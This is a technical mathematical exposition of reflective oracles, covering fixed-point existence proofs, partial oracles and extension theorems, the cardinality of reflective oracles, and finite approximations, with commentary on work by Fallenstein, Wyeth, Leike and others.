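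The equations can settle a machine's value without an infinite sum. Take the machine that flips a fair coin until it gets heads and outputs 1 if the first heads comes on an odd-numbered flip. If it remembers only whether the next flip is odd or even, it is back in its starting state after two tails. Its value e therefore satisfies

e = 1/2 + 1/2 · (1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · e) = 1/2 + e/4,

so e = 2/3, the same as the sum 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … gave.

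A machine that alternates forever between two states A and B gives the equations eval(A) = eval(B) and eval(B) = eval(A), which any common value satisfies. This is why the oracle's answers about machines that never halt are not fixed. For the machine J, which outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise loops, the equations give eval(J) = 0.3 + 0.2c, where c is the value of the looping state. As c goes from 0 to 1, eval(J) goes from 0.3 to 0.5, the range found earlier.

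If A turns into B after one step, the two must have the same cutoff at a fixed point. The definition of a reflective oracle doesn't require this, and would accept a cutoff of 0 for A and 1 for B. The agreement doesn't extend to a separate program that simulates A, because that program has its own loop of states, which can have a different value.

### Why a fixed point is a reflective oracle

Suppose (query, eval) is a fixed point, and let O be the oracle that answers 1 to (M, p) with probability query(M, p). It remains to show that eval(M), which satisfies only one-step rules, has the right relation to what M does over a whole run.

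Let a(M, T) be the probability that M, using O, outputs 1 within T steps, and let b(M, T) be the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. The claim is that for every machine M and every T,

a(M, T) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − b(M, T).

The proof is by induction on T, for all machines together.

1. For T = 0, no machine has output anything yet, so the claim is just that eval(M) is between 0 and 1.
2. Suppose the claim holds for T, and consider a machine M with T + 1 steps available. If M halts immediately with output 1, all three quantities are 1. If it halts with output 0, all three are 0. If it halts with some other output, the bounds are 0 and 1, and any value lies between them.
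3. If M takes a deterministic step to N, then N has T steps left. So a(M, T + 1) = a(N, T), which is at most eval(N), and eval(N) = eval(M). The upper bound works in the same way.
4. If M flips a coin, its value and both of its bounds are averages of those for N and N′, with the same weights. Averaging preserves the inequalities.
5. If M calls the oracle, the argument is the same as for a coin flip, with weights 1 − q and q.

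The last step requires separate oracle calls to be independent. After M receives the answer 1, it must continue exactly as a fresh run of N′ would. If the oracle had to repeat earlier answers, the rest of the run would depend on what M had already asked, and eval(N′) would be the wrong number to use.

As T grows, a(M, T) rises to the probability P(1) that M ever outputs 1, and b(M, T) rises to the probability P(0) that it ever outputs 0. So

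P(1) ≤ eval(M) ≤ 1 − P(0).

The oracle always answers 1 below eval(M) and always answers 0 above it, so eval(M) is the cutoff that a step reflective oracle needs. For the coin-flipping machine above, the bounds are 1/2 and 1 after one flip, 1/2 and 3/4 after two, and 5/8 and 3/4 after three, and they converge to 2/3. For the looping state A, the bounds stay at 0 and 1.

The 2015 appendix covers this induction in one sentence, which slightly misstates the upper bound on eval(M) as the probability that M returns something other than 0 within T steps. For T = 0 that probability is 0, so the bound would fail whenever eval(M) is positive. The correct bound, evidently the one Fallenstein and colleagues mean, is the probability that M has not returned 0 within T steps.

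### The Kakutani–Fan theorem

What remains is to show that f has a fixed point. Brouwer's theorem says that a continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself always has one. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani generalised this to set-valued maps, and Nash used Kakutani's version to prove that games have equilibria, so the finite case in the previous section already depends on it indirectly. The full case needs the extension to infinitely many dimensions that Ky Fan published in 1952:

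*Let K be a non-empty, compact, convex subset of a locally convex topological vector space. Let f send each point of K to a non-empty, closed, convex subset of K, and suppose that f has a closed graph. Then some point x of K belongs to f(x).*

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. In the spaces used here, a set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. A topological vector space is a space whose points can be added together and multiplied by numbers, with both operations continuous. It is locally convex if every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex neighbourhood of that point.

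K is the set of all candidates. Each candidate has one coordinate from 0 to 1 for every query and one for every machine, so K is a cube with countably many dimensions. It lies in the space of all lists of real numbers indexed by the same queries and machines. That space has the *product topology*, in which a sequence of candidates converges when each coordinate converges, even if some converge much more slowly than others. The space is locally convex because the real line is, and products preserve local convexity.

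K is convex because any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. It is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, which says that any product of compact sets is compact. Since there are only countably many coordinates, a diagonal argument also proves compactness directly. Any sequence of candidates has a subsequence along which the first coordinate converges, which in turn has a subsequence along which the second converges, and so on. The sequence made of the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on converges in every coordinate.

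Each coordinate of (query′, eval′) has exactly one rule, which either fixes it at a single number or lets it take any value in [0, 1]. So f maps each candidate to a product of single points and intervals [0, 1], which is non-empty, closed and convex.

We need to show that the map f has a closed graph. Suppose a sequence of candidates (queryₙ, evalₙ) converges to (query, eval), and for each n, f permits the correction (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ). If these corrections converge to (query′, eval′), then f must permit (query′, eval′) as a correction of (query, eval).

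- Each rule for eval′ either sets it to a constant, leaves it free or gives it by a formula with at most three numbers, using only addition and multiplication. Equations of this kind still hold in the limit.
- If eval(M) > p, then evalₙ(M) > p for every n from some point on. From there on query′ₙ(M, p) is 1, so its limit is 1, as the rule requires. The case eval(M) < p is the same with 0 in place of 1.
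- If eval(M) = p, query′(M, p) may be anything, so there is nothing to check.

All the hypotheses hold, so f has a fixed point, and a reflective oracle exists. Fallenstein and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result that also lets one prescribe the answers outside a chosen set of queries.

### What fails without each hypothesis

The liar machine's single query shows why the map needs convex values and a closed graph. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (L, 1/2), and let g(x) be the set of answer probabilities that the definition permits, given how L then behaves. The map g is the one graphed in the previous section, with a vertical segment at x = 1/2.

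Suppose the oracle may answer only with certainty, so that g(1/2) contains just 0 and 1. The graph is still closed, and each set g(x) is still closed and non-empty. But g(1/2) is no longer convex and doesn't contain 1/2, so g no longer has a fixed point.

Suppose instead that the oracle may randomise but must answer 0 at equality, so that g(1/2) contains only 0. Every set g(x) is now convex, but the graph of g isn't closed, because it contains the pair (1/2 − 1/n, 1) for every integer n ≥ 2 but not the limit of these pairs, (1/2, 1). Again g has no fixed point.

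The permitted answer is 1 just below x = 1/2 and 0 just above it, so a closed graph must include both answers at x = 1/2. Convexity then requires every value in between. Letting the oracle answer a borderline query with any probability is therefore the smallest exception that satisfies the theorem's conditions.

Compactness rules out cases like the map that adds 1 to every real number, which has no fixed point. Whether the cube is compact depends on the topology. If we measured the distance between two candidates by the largest difference in any coordinate, the cube wouldn't be compact. The sequence whose nth candidate is 1 in coordinate n and 0 elsewhere would have no convergent subsequence, because any two of its members would be at distance 1. In the product topology, the same sequence converges to the candidate that is 0 everywhere, because each coordinate is 1 only once.

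In the product topology, two nearby candidates agree approximately on some finite list of coordinates but may differ completely on the rest. A rule that depended on infinitely many coordinates could therefore jump between neighbouring candidates. None of the rules for f depends on infinitely many coordinates, because each uses values at most one step ahead.

### Why machines no longer have to halt

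The map in Fallenstein's 2014 proof sent an oracle O directly to the oracles that answer correctly about machines running with O, without using an eval function. The closed-graph argument therefore required the probability P(M^O = 1) to change continuously with O.

This is true for a machine that halts with probability 1. The earlier argument for a single query also covers many queries, because M can reach only finitely many of them in any given number of steps.

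But we can't assume in advance which oracle will be a fixed point, so the map needs a closed graph at *every* oracle, including ones that are wrong about everything. That is why the 2014 version gave useful answers only about machines that halt with probability 1 whatever oracle they use.

The machine R, which repeats the query (R, 1/2) until the answer is 0 and then outputs 1, shows the problem with the original rule. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x < 1, R outputs 1 with certainty, so the correct answer is 1. If x = 1, R never outputs anything, so the correct answer under the original rule is 0. The graph of the correct answer against x is therefore missing the limit point (1, 1).

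Now apply the one-step rules. After an answer of 0, R moves to a state that outputs 1, and after an answer of 1, it is back where it started. So its value e satisfies

e = (1 − x) · 1 + x · e, or equivalently (1 − x)(1 − e) = 0.

Either e = 1 or x = 1. If x were below 1, e would be 1, and the rule for query would then require x = 1, a contradiction. So x = 1, and the equation then holds for every e. The rule for query only requires e to be at least 1/2. Where the true probability jumps from 1 to 0, the graph of the one-step equation has a vertical segment joining the two values, as the liar machine's graph does because of the freedom at equality.

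Whether M halts matters only in the induction, when T goes to infinity. The fixed point already exists by then, and if M doesn't halt, its bounds never meet.

### When sequences are enough

Fan stated his theorem with a condition called upper semicontinuity, which means that any open set containing f(x) also contains f(y) for every y close enough to x. When K is compact and the values of f are closed, this is equivalent to a closed graph. However, the proof above checked the closed graph only for sequences, which isn't enough in a general topological space, because a set can contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its points and still not be closed.

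Cole Wyeth raised this as a "nitpick" in a comment on Benya_Fallenstein's January 2015 post. Sequences are enough if the space is metrizable, meaning that some notion of distance produces its topology. Here they are enough because there are only countably many machines and rational thresholds. If we number the coordinates 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define the distance between two candidates c and d as

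|c₁ − d₁|/2 + |c₂ − d₂|/4 + |c₃ − d₃|/8 + …

A sequence of candidates converges in this distance exactly when every coordinate converges. The January post mentioned countability as the reason for using sequences but didn't explain the connection, and the 2015 paper left the remark out. Wyeth and colleagues restored it with a proof. They show that every neighbourhood of a point contains one from a fixed countable list, then apply a standard theorem that a topological vector space with such a list is metrizable.

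With uncountably many coordinates, a set can contain the limit of every convergent sequence of its points and still not be closed. For example, take one coordinate for every real number, and consider the set of points with only countably many non-zero coordinates. The limit of any convergent sequence of these points is also in the set. The point with 1 in every coordinate is not in the set, but every neighbourhood of it contains members of the set, because a neighbourhood restricts only finitely many coordinates. This does not affect the theorem about oracles, because the same closed-graph argument works with uncountably many coordinates if one replaces sequences with nets, a generalisation of sequences that can be used to identify closed sets in any space.

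### Is Brouwer's theorem enough?

The one-step rules came from a comment exchange on Fallenstein's first Turing-machine post. Christiano asked whether machines had to halt with every oracle, since he remembered the result holding without that condition. He also thought Brouwer's theorem would suffice in place of Kakutani's. He proposed updating the probability that a state leads to output 1 using only the probabilities for the states that can follow it and for the machine it queries. Each new probability is then a continuous function of a few old ones.

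This works for an oracle without thresholds. When asked about a machine X, this oracle answers 1 with the same probability that X outputs 1, so its answer probability varies continuously with X's output probability. A liar machine asks the oracle about itself and outputs the opposite of the answer, so its probability x of outputting 1 satisfies x = 1 − x and equals 1/2. But each call only returns a sample of X's behaviour, so a machine can't determine from a single call whether X's probability of outputting 1 is above or below 1/2.

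Fallenstein replied that thresholds bring the jump back. Let Y be the machine that calls the oracle on some query (X, p) and outputs the answer, so that Y outputs 1 with probability O(X, p). Take any threshold t strictly between 0 and 1. The updated answer to (Y, t) must be 1 when O(X, p) is above t and 0 when it is below t. A map that picks a single answer in every case therefore jumps when O(X, p) crosses t, so Brouwer's theorem, which requires a continuous map, doesn't apply. Fallenstein's rule of thumb was that exact optimality needs Kakutani's theorem, because the best choice can change abruptly when two options are nearly equal, but Brouwer's is enough if one tolerates a small error ε.

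Christiano was right that a one-step update removes the halting condition, and Fallenstein was right to keep the set-valued map. Fallenstein first considered recovering each state's probability from the oracle's own answers, using the procedure described earlier, which takes a step of binary search, flips a coin and stops on heads. The result is an infinite sum, which is continuous because later answers have smaller and smaller weights. The January post replaced this sum with a separate function, eval, which makes the rules much shorter.

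### A second proof, by smoothing the jump

One can still derive the exact result from Brouwer's theorem by allowing a small error and then letting it shrink to zero.

Choose a width ε > 0 and replace the three rules for query′ with a ramp:

- if eval(M) is at least p + ε, then query′(M, p) = 1;
- if eval(M) is at most p − ε, then query′(M, p) = 0;
- in between, query′(M, p) = 1/2 + (eval(M) − p)/(2ε).

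We keep the one-step rules for eval′ but use 0 wherever they leave the number free. The map then gives a single corrected candidate, and each of its coordinates is a continuous function of at most three coordinates of the old candidate.

Consider the liar machine with threshold 0.3, which outputs the opposite of the answer to the query about itself at 0.3. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, and the ramp gives

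x = 1/2 + (0.7 − x)/(2ε), so x = (0.7 + ε)/(1 + 2ε).

| Width ε | Probability that the oracle answers 1 | Probability that the machine outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6667 | 0.3333 |
| 0.01 | 0.6961 | 0.3039 |
| 0.001 | 0.6996 | 0.3004 |

None of these oracles is reflective. In each row the machine outputs 1 with probability slightly above 0.3, so the oracle should always answer 1. But it breaks this rule only when the machine's probability is within ε of the threshold. As ε shrinks, the numbers approach the exact solution, 0.7 and 0.3.

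To handle all queries at once, we number the coordinates of a candidate 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each n, we set ε = 1/n, hold every coordinate after the nth at 0, and apply the smoothed rules only to the first n. This defines a continuous map from an n-dimensional cube to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point cₙ. The candidate cₙ satisfies the smoothed rules on its first n coordinates.

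Since the cube of all candidates is compact, some subsequence of c₁, c₂, c₃, … converges to a candidate (query, eval). This limit is a fixed point of the original map f:

- Any given rule for eval involves finitely many coordinates. For large enough n they are all among the first n, so cₙ satisfies the rule as an equation, and the equation still holds in the limit.
- Suppose eval(M) > p. Along the subsequence, the value for M is eventually larger than p + 1/n, because it converges to something above p while 1/n goes to 0. From then on the ramp gives exactly 1 for the query (M, p), so query(M, p) = 1. The case eval(M) < p is the same with 0.
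- If eval(M) = p, the limit can be any number from 0 to 1, and f permits all of them.

So Brouwer's theorem is enough if one applies it infinitely many times and then takes a limit. The set-valued map reappears in the last step because the limit of increasingly steep ramps is a vertical segment.

This route also avoids the axiom of choice, which says that one can make infinitely many arbitrary selections at once. Leike and colleagues list that axiom among the ingredients of the 2015 proof, where it presumably enters through Tychonoff's theorem, whose general form is equivalent to the axiom. This route can use definite rules instead. The fixed points at stage n form a closed set, so we can take the one with the smallest first coordinate, breaking ties by the second coordinate, and so on. To choose the subsequence, we can repeatedly halve the range of a coordinate and keep the lower half whenever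 infinitely many terms fall in it.

The smoothed approach doesn't produce every reflective oracle. For example, suppose a machine flips a fair coin and makes no oracle calls. At threshold 1/2, the ramp gives an answer probability of exactly 1/2 once n is large enough, whatever its width, so the limit is always 1/2. The map f allows any answer probability for this query.

### Larger output alphabets

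With outputs other than 0 and 1, one number per machine is not enough. If each symbol had its own value, the one-step rules wouldn't make the values add up to 1. For the machine that alternates between states A and B, the rules require only that A and B have the same value for each symbol, so both could have the value 1 for each of *a*, *b* and *c*.

Wyeth and colleagues solve this by changing the space so that eval(M) is a probability vector, a list of non-negative numbers, one for each symbol, that add up to 1. The query function has a separate number for each machine, threshold and symbol, and needs no such restriction because its rules already relate it to eval.

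The one-step rules carry over with little change. A machine that halts with output *b* has the vector with 1 for *b* and 0 for everything else. A deterministic step copies the next state's vector, and a coin flip or an oracle call averages two vectors. If a machine halts with something that isn't a symbol of the alphabet, any probability vector is allowed.

For example, suppose a machine asks whether it outputs *a* with probability above 1/3. If the answer is 0 it outputs *a*, and if the answer is 1 it flips a fair coin to choose between *b* and *c*. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the machine's vector is

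(1 − x)·(1, 0, 0) + x·(0, 1/2, 1/2) = (1 − x, x/2, x/2).

By the usual argument 1 − x must be 1/3, so x = 2/3 and each symbol has probability 1/3.

The set of probability vectors is compact and convex, so the new space of candidates is too. The only hypothesis that must be checked again is that f always permits at least one correction. With two outputs this was obvious, since each number had its own rule and any value between 0 and 1 was allowed. Now the corrected numbers for a machine must also add up to 1, which they do because an average of probability vectors is a probability vector. The rest of the proof applies to each symbol separately. If the alphabet is divided into types, such as one player's moves and another's, eval(M) becomes a list of probability vectors, one for each type.

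The January 2015 post had already used the same device for machines that write an endless string of bits, where eval(M) is a probability distribution over infinite strings. If machine M writes a 1 and moves to state N, eval(M) gives strings starting with 101 the same probability that eval(N) gives strings starting with 01. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the induction only has to prove the lower bound.

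### No algorithm and no unique answer

The theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no method for finding one. Applying the map repeatedly can lead to a cycle, as correcting the answers in Matching Pennies did. For the liar machine, the pair (query(L, 1/2), eval(L)) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0), without reaching the fixed point (1/2, 1/2).

Each stage of the smoothed proof involves only finitely many numbers, which a computer can approximate. The difficulty is in choosing the subsequence. This requires knowing which half of an interval contains infinitely many of the values, and no finite number of stages determines that. Some obstacle of this kind is unavoidable, because reflective oracles are not computable.

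The 2015 proof leaves open how far the completed probabilities are from computable. Wyeth and colleagues recall that these probabilities looked as if they might lie outside the arithmetic hierarchy, in which case no finite level in the hierarchy of halting oracles would have been enough to compute them.

There can be more than one fixed point. The truth-teller, for example, has three solutions, 0, 1/2 and 1, and each gives a fixed point. Smoothing doesn't rule any of them out, since all three are also fixed points of the ramp for every width below 1/2. The average of two solutions is not always a solution. For the truth-teller, 1/4 is halfway between 0 and 1/2 but is not a solution. However, the limit of a convergent sequence of fixed points is always a fixed point, because each term is a permitted correction of itself and the graph of permitted corrections is closed.

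## Partial oracles: fixing some answers in advance

The truth-teller T outputs the oracle's answer to (T, 1/2) and has three consistent solutions. The fixed-point proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but not which of the three solutions it contains. To get a particular solution, we can fix the answers about T first and then look for a fixed point among the oracles that give those answers. Whether this works depends on how the fixed answers interact with the oracle's other answers.

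### Three meanings of "partial"

In January 2015, Benya_Fallenstein used "partial oracle" for a function that answers only some queries. Fallenstein and colleagues work instead with an oracle that answers every query but is *reflective on R*, meaning that it must be correct only on queries in a set R. Leike and colleagues use "k-partial oracle" for a finite table of rounded answers, which they need to approximate complete oracles.

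| Term | Queries it answers | Form of the answers | Where they must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial oracle | Any chosen set | Exact | Nowhere, by definition |
| Oracle reflective on R | All | Exact | On R |
| k-partial oracle | The first k in a fixed list | Multiples of 2^−k | Nowhere, by definition |

From here on, "extends" also has a stricter meaning. A complete oracle extends a partial oracle if it gives exactly the same answers wherever the partial oracle gives one. Earlier, a table for k + 1 queries extended a table for k queries if their common entries differed by at most 2^−(k+1), so the answers could shift a little at each stage.

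### The extension theorem

An oracle O′ *reflects* an oracle O if the answers of O′ are correct about machines that run with O. A reflective oracle is one that reflects itself.

A partial oracle π is reflective if, for every complete oracle O that extends π, some oracle O′ reflects O and extends π, so however we fill in the remaining answers, the fixed ones never need correcting. Every reflective partial oracle extends to a complete reflective oracle. Fallenstein proved this first for the 2014 oracles and then for the version with completed probabilities.

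The proof applies the fixed-point argument to a smaller space, the set of candidates in the cube that extend π. This set is non-empty, convex and compact. The new map sends each oracle in the set to those of its corrections that also extend π. These sets of corrections are closed and convex, and the map's graph is closed because a limit of oracles that extend π also extends π.

The only remaining hypothesis is that every oracle in the slice has at least one correction that is also in the slice. This can fail, but the definition of a reflective partial oracle requires exactly this condition. If π fixes nothing, the condition holds automatically, and the theorem reduces to the existence of a reflective oracle.

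Benya_Fallenstein's January proof applies the map to all oracles, including those that don't extend π. This must be a slip, since the assumption about π covers only those that do.

### Which answers can be fixed

If a machine halts and its only oracle call is about itself, we can quickly test a fixed answer by working out how the machine would behave given that answer and checking whether the answer is consistent with that behaviour. The answers that pass are the consistent solutions found earlier. For the liar machine at threshold 1/2, we can fix the probability of answering 1 at 1/2 but not at 0.9. At 0.9, the machine would output 1 with probability 0.1, so the answer would need correcting to 0. For the truth-teller, we can fix the probability at 0, 1/2 or 1, but not at 0.3, which would also need correcting to 0.

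When machines query each other, we may have to fix several answers together to keep the partial oracle reflective. In Matching Pennies, A = O(B, 1/2) and B = 1 − O(A, 1/2), and every reflective oracle answers 1 to (A, 1/2) with probability 1/2. But the partial oracle that fixes only this answer isn't reflective, because it can be extended to an oracle that answers 1 to (B, 1/2) with probability 0.9. A then outputs 1 with probability 0.9, so the oracle would have to answer 1 to (A, 1/2) with probability 1. If we fix both answers to be 1 with probability 1/2, the partial oracle is reflective.

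So the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A partial oracle has a complete reflective extension if and only if it is part of some reflective partial oracle, possibly a much larger one. The theorem proves the "if" direction. The "only if" direction holds because a complete reflective oracle is itself a reflective partial oracle, since its only extension is itself.

Two answers can also be possible separately but not together. Let C = O(D, 1/2) and D = O(C, 1/2), so that each machine outputs the oracle's answer about the other. Some reflective oracles always answer 1 about C, and others always answer 0 about D. If we fix both of these answers, D outputs 1 and C outputs 0, so both answers are wrong however we choose the rest of the oracle's answers.

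### Fixing completed probabilities too

In the version for machines that may never halt, Benya_Fallenstein's partial oracles can, and usually must, fix the completed probabilities, eval(M), as well as the answers.

Take the liar machine L again, with its final states L₀, which outputs 1, and L₁, which outputs 0. Suppose π fixes only the answer to (L, 1/2), at 1/2. This passed the test above, but now a candidate that extends π may have eval(L) = 0.9, and then the corrected answer to (L, 1/2) must be 1. Fixing eval(L) at 1/2 as well isn't enough, because the corrected value of eval(L) is the average of eval(L₀) and eval(L₁), and both of those may be 0 in a candidate.

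We therefore also fix eval(L₀) = 1 and eval(L₁) = 0, and assign 1/2 to each state that L passes through while writing its query. The rules for the fixed numbers then use only other fixed numbers, so the rest of the candidate cannot affect them.

Fixing some answers in advance also lets us choose how the oracle treats a machine that loops forever without calling it. We pick any number c from 0 to 1 and fix eval at c for every state in the machine's run. Each state's corrected value is the value of the next state, which is also c. The 2014 oracles didn't allow this choice, because they had to answer 0 about every machine that might loop.

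### Correct on R, fixed elsewhere

A theorem in the 2015 paper by Fallenstein and colleagues states that for any oracle O and any set R of queries, there is an oracle O′ that is reflective on R and gives the same answers as O on every query outside R. The answers outside R are the ones fixed in advance, and the theorem places no condition on them.

The proof needs one more rule for the corrected answers. If (M, p) is outside R, then query′(M, p) is the answer probability that O gives, regardless of the rest of the candidate. This constant value always exists and stays the same under limits, so the map still meets every hypothesis of the Kakutani–Fan theorem. The fixed answers can't cause a contradiction because they aren't required to be correct.

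However, O′ may be wrong outside R. Let N be a machine that always outputs 1, and let Q be a machine that calls the oracle on (N, 1/2) and outputs the answer. Suppose O always answers 0 and R contains only (Q, 1/2). Then O′ wrongly answers 0 on (N, 1/2), so Q outputs 0, and O′ correctly answers 0 on (Q, 1/2). An oracle that is reflective on R answers the queries in R correctly for machines that call that same oracle, even if it gives those machines wrong answers to other queries.

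Even if the original oracle is correct everywhere, the answers we keep from it can become wrong. Suppose O is reflective and always answers 1 to (T, 1/2), so that the truth-teller T always outputs 1, and let R contain only (T, 1/2). The theorem allows O′ to answer 0 to that query. T then never outputs 1, so the answer of 1 to (T, 1/4), which we kept from O, is now wrong.

The theorem's wording also needs care because it involves two oracles, and in the 2015 paper (M, p) counts as a query relative to an oracle only if M halts with probability 1 when run with that oracle. Let W repeat the call (W, 1/2) until the answer is 0 and then output 1. If O always answers 0, W halts after one call, so (W, 1/2) is a query relative to O. But no oracle O′ can meet the original two conditions on this pair, as shown earlier. The appendix avoids the problem by proving the version with cutoffs, in which O′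 can always answer 1 while W runs forever. In that version, R can be any set of pairs of machines and thresholds.

Fallenstein and colleagues mention that their Nash equilibrium proof for finite sets can also handle fixed answers, but omit the details. The natural change is to put the fixed answers into the payoff polynomials as constants. R then no longer has to be closed, because a machine can make queries outside R and receive fixed answers.

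### Machines that query only one another

Wyeth and colleagues give a condition under which the new oracle is correct on every query. A set S of machines is *closed* if its members call the oracle only about machines in S. This definition resembles that of the closed sets of queries in the finite proof, but a set of machines covers queries about each member at every threshold.

Suppose that an oracle O is already correct on every query about the machines in S.

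1. Let R be the set of all queries about machines outside S. By the 2015 theorem, some oracle O′ is reflective on R and agrees with O on every query about machines in S.
2. The machines in S make calls only about one another. They receive the same answers from O′ as from O, with the same probabilities, so they behave in the same way with both.
3. The answers of O about them were correct, so the same answers are still correct with O′.

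O′ is therefore reflective on all queries. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a linearly independent set of vectors to a basis.

The argument fails if S isn't closed. In Matching Pennies, let S contain only A, and let O answer 1 to (B, 1/2) with probability 0.9. A then outputs 1 with probability 0.9, and O is correct about A if it always answers 1 to (A, 1/2). We keep this answer and solve for the rest. B outputs the opposite of this answer, so it always outputs 0, and O′ must always answer 0 to (B, 1/2). A then always outputs 0, so the answer we kept for (A, 1/2) is wrong.

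The liar machine forms a closed set by itself, and so does any machine that makes no oracle calls. If a machine picks a query at random from the full list, any closed set that contains it must contain every machine, so we can't fix the answers about it without also fixing the answers about every other machine.

The condition also covers the finite, closed and bounded sets of queries from the finite proof, because the machines in such a set query the oracle only about one another. Nash's theorem gives answers to the queries in the set. These answers fix each machine's probability of outputting 1, which determines correct answers at all the other thresholds. Any finite solution therefore extends to a complete reflective oracle.

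We can also keep the solutions for different finite sets consistent by solving the sets in order. After solving one set, we hold its answers fixed while solving the next, larger set. The machines in the smaller set never call the oracle on the new queries, so their behaviour doesn't change. Repeating this gives consistent answers about every machine that belongs to some finite, closed and bounded set. It doesn't cover the machine that picks a random query, for which we still need the infinite-dimensional theorem.

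### How many reflective oracles there are

Adding n unused instructions to the truth-teller's code gives a different machine, Tₙ, which calls the oracle on (Tₙ, 1/2) and outputs the answer. The machines T₁, T₂, T₃, ... form a closed set, and none depends on another. We can therefore choose separately for each machine whether it always outputs 0 or always outputs 1, and fix the oracle's answers about it to match.

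So for any infinite sequence of bits, some reflective oracle encodes that sequence in its answers about these machines, and a machine can read the nth bit by calling the oracle on (Tₙ, 1/2). There are uncountably many such sequences, so there are uncountably many reflective oracles.

The sequence need not be computable. For example, its nth bit can be 1 if the nth ordinary program halts and 0 if it doesn't. A machine with the resulting oracle can decide with one call whether an ordinary program halts. This is compatible with Leike and colleagues' halting theorem, which rules out only a machine that works with *every* reflective oracle. The diagonal argument doesn't apply, because the sequence covers only programs that make no oracle calls.

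### Every probability measure, but not all at once

We can specify a probability measure on infinite bit sequences by stating, for every finite string x, the probability that the next bit after x is 1.

Wyeth and colleagues point out that any such measure is computable with a suitable reflective oracle. For each string x, take a machine that has x in its code and loops forever without calling the oracle. These machines form a closed set. They never output anything, so any cutoff from 0 to 1 is correct, and we can set it to the measure's probability of a 1 after x. The rest of the oracle exists by the argument above. A machine can then find each probability to any precision by binary search.

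For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability c, and no ordinary program can compute c. One looping machine with cutoff c is enough to make the coin's behaviour computable from the oracle. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that some reflective oracles are not even limit-computable, meaning that no program can produce approximations that converge to their answers.

Measures that an ordinary program can compute to any precision don't need a special oracle. Wyeth and colleagues prove that each has a single machine that represents it with every reflective oracle. Given a string x, the machine divides the probability of x followed by a 1 by the probability of x, and outputs 1 with the resulting probability. If x has probability zero, the machine may run forever, and different oracles may complete its output differently. This doesn't affect the measure, because every string that starts with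 x also has probability zero.

No single oracle makes all measures computable. Each machine has only one completed measure with a given oracle, so that oracle gives only countably many. But there are uncountably many measures, since the coin above gives a different one for every real number c from 0 to 1.

We can also construct a missing measure directly. Let μₙ be the nth measure on the list. We build a sequence whose nth bit is 1 if μₙ assigns probability at most 1/2 to a 1 after the first n − 1 bits, and 0 otherwise. The measure that assigns this sequence probability 1 isn't on the list, because each μₙ assigns probability at most 1/2 to the nth bit given the earlier bits.

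A machine V with the oracle can try to produce this sequence by calling the oracle about the nth machine's next bit at threshold 1/2 and outputting the opposite of the answer as its own nth bit. But V is also on the list, say at position m. For its mth bit, V calls the oracle about that same bit and outputs the opposite of the answer, like the liar machine, so the bit is a fair coin flip. V therefore gives no sequence probability 1 and does not produce the missing measure.

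### Fixing behaviour instead of answers

Fallenstein and colleagues build any chosen Nash equilibrium of a game with two actions per player into a reflective oracle. Each player's action is the answer to a single oracle call, and they fix the probabilities of those answers to match the equilibrium. The fixed answers are correct because no player could gain by changing strategy, and by the theorem they can be extended to a full reflective oracle.

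When players can call the oracle more than once, a choice of behaviour may not correspond to any oracle. Suppose player F flips a fair coin and player G has three moves. G calls the oracle on (F, 1/2) and makes move 3 if the answer is 0. If the answer is 1, G repeats the call, then makes move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. The query is borderline, so a reflective oracle may answer 1 with any probability x. G therefore makes moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x.

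| Behaviour of G | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| x = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of the two rows above | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| x = √0.625 ≈ 0.79 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

No reflective oracle produces the average, because G makes move 1 with probability 62.5% only if x = √0.625, which gives the other two moves the wrong probabilities. The permitted answers form a convex set, since x can be any number from 0 to 1, but the resulting behaviours lie on a curve. Kakutani's theorem requires convex sets, so a proof that works with behaviours can't simply use the ones that different oracles produce.

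This difficulty came up in work on cooperative oracles, which Garrabrant introduced as a refinement of reflective oracles. Each machine there also has a utility function, perhaps written as a comment in its source code, and the existence proof finds a fixed point among the players' strategies. An attempt to turn an arbitrary such fixed point into a complete reflective oracle succeeded only under extra assumptions, including that each player's strategy changes continuously with the others'. Best responses in Matching Pennies violate that assumption because they jump from always heads to always tails as the opponent's probability of heads crosses 1/2. Players that never halt would make the set of behaviours convex, since the oracle could complete their moves with any probabilities, but such players would never make a move.

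## Finite approximations that converge to a complete oracle

The fixed-point theorem gives no way to find a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues (2016) describe a program that approximates one. The program builds finite tables of rounded answers, each longer and more precise than the one before, and backtracks when it reaches a table it can't extend. Leike credits Fallenstein with the first sketch of the proof. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues revised the construction in a paper that Wyeth describes in *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem* (2025) as a "journal version" of the 2016 paper. The numbers below follow the revision, which corrects a constant.

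### Running a machine with a finite table

A program can list all queries in a fixed order, q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. A k-partial oracle is a table that assigns each of the first k queries an answer probability that is a multiple of 2^−k. For k = 1 the entry can be 0, 1/2 or 1, so there are three tables. Both papers give two, an error that doesn't affect the argument. In general the number of tables is finite and equals (2^k + 1)^k, which is 729 for k = 3 and about 10^30 for k = 10.

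A machine can't run with such a table in the usual way, because the table is incomplete and its entries are rounded. It runs under these rules instead:

1. If the machine is still running after k steps, stop it.
2. If it calls one of the first k queries, and the entry for that query is v, return 1 with probability v − 2^−k and 0 with probability 1 − v − 2^−k, treating negative numbers as 0. Otherwise, stop the machine.
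3. If it calls any later query, stop it.

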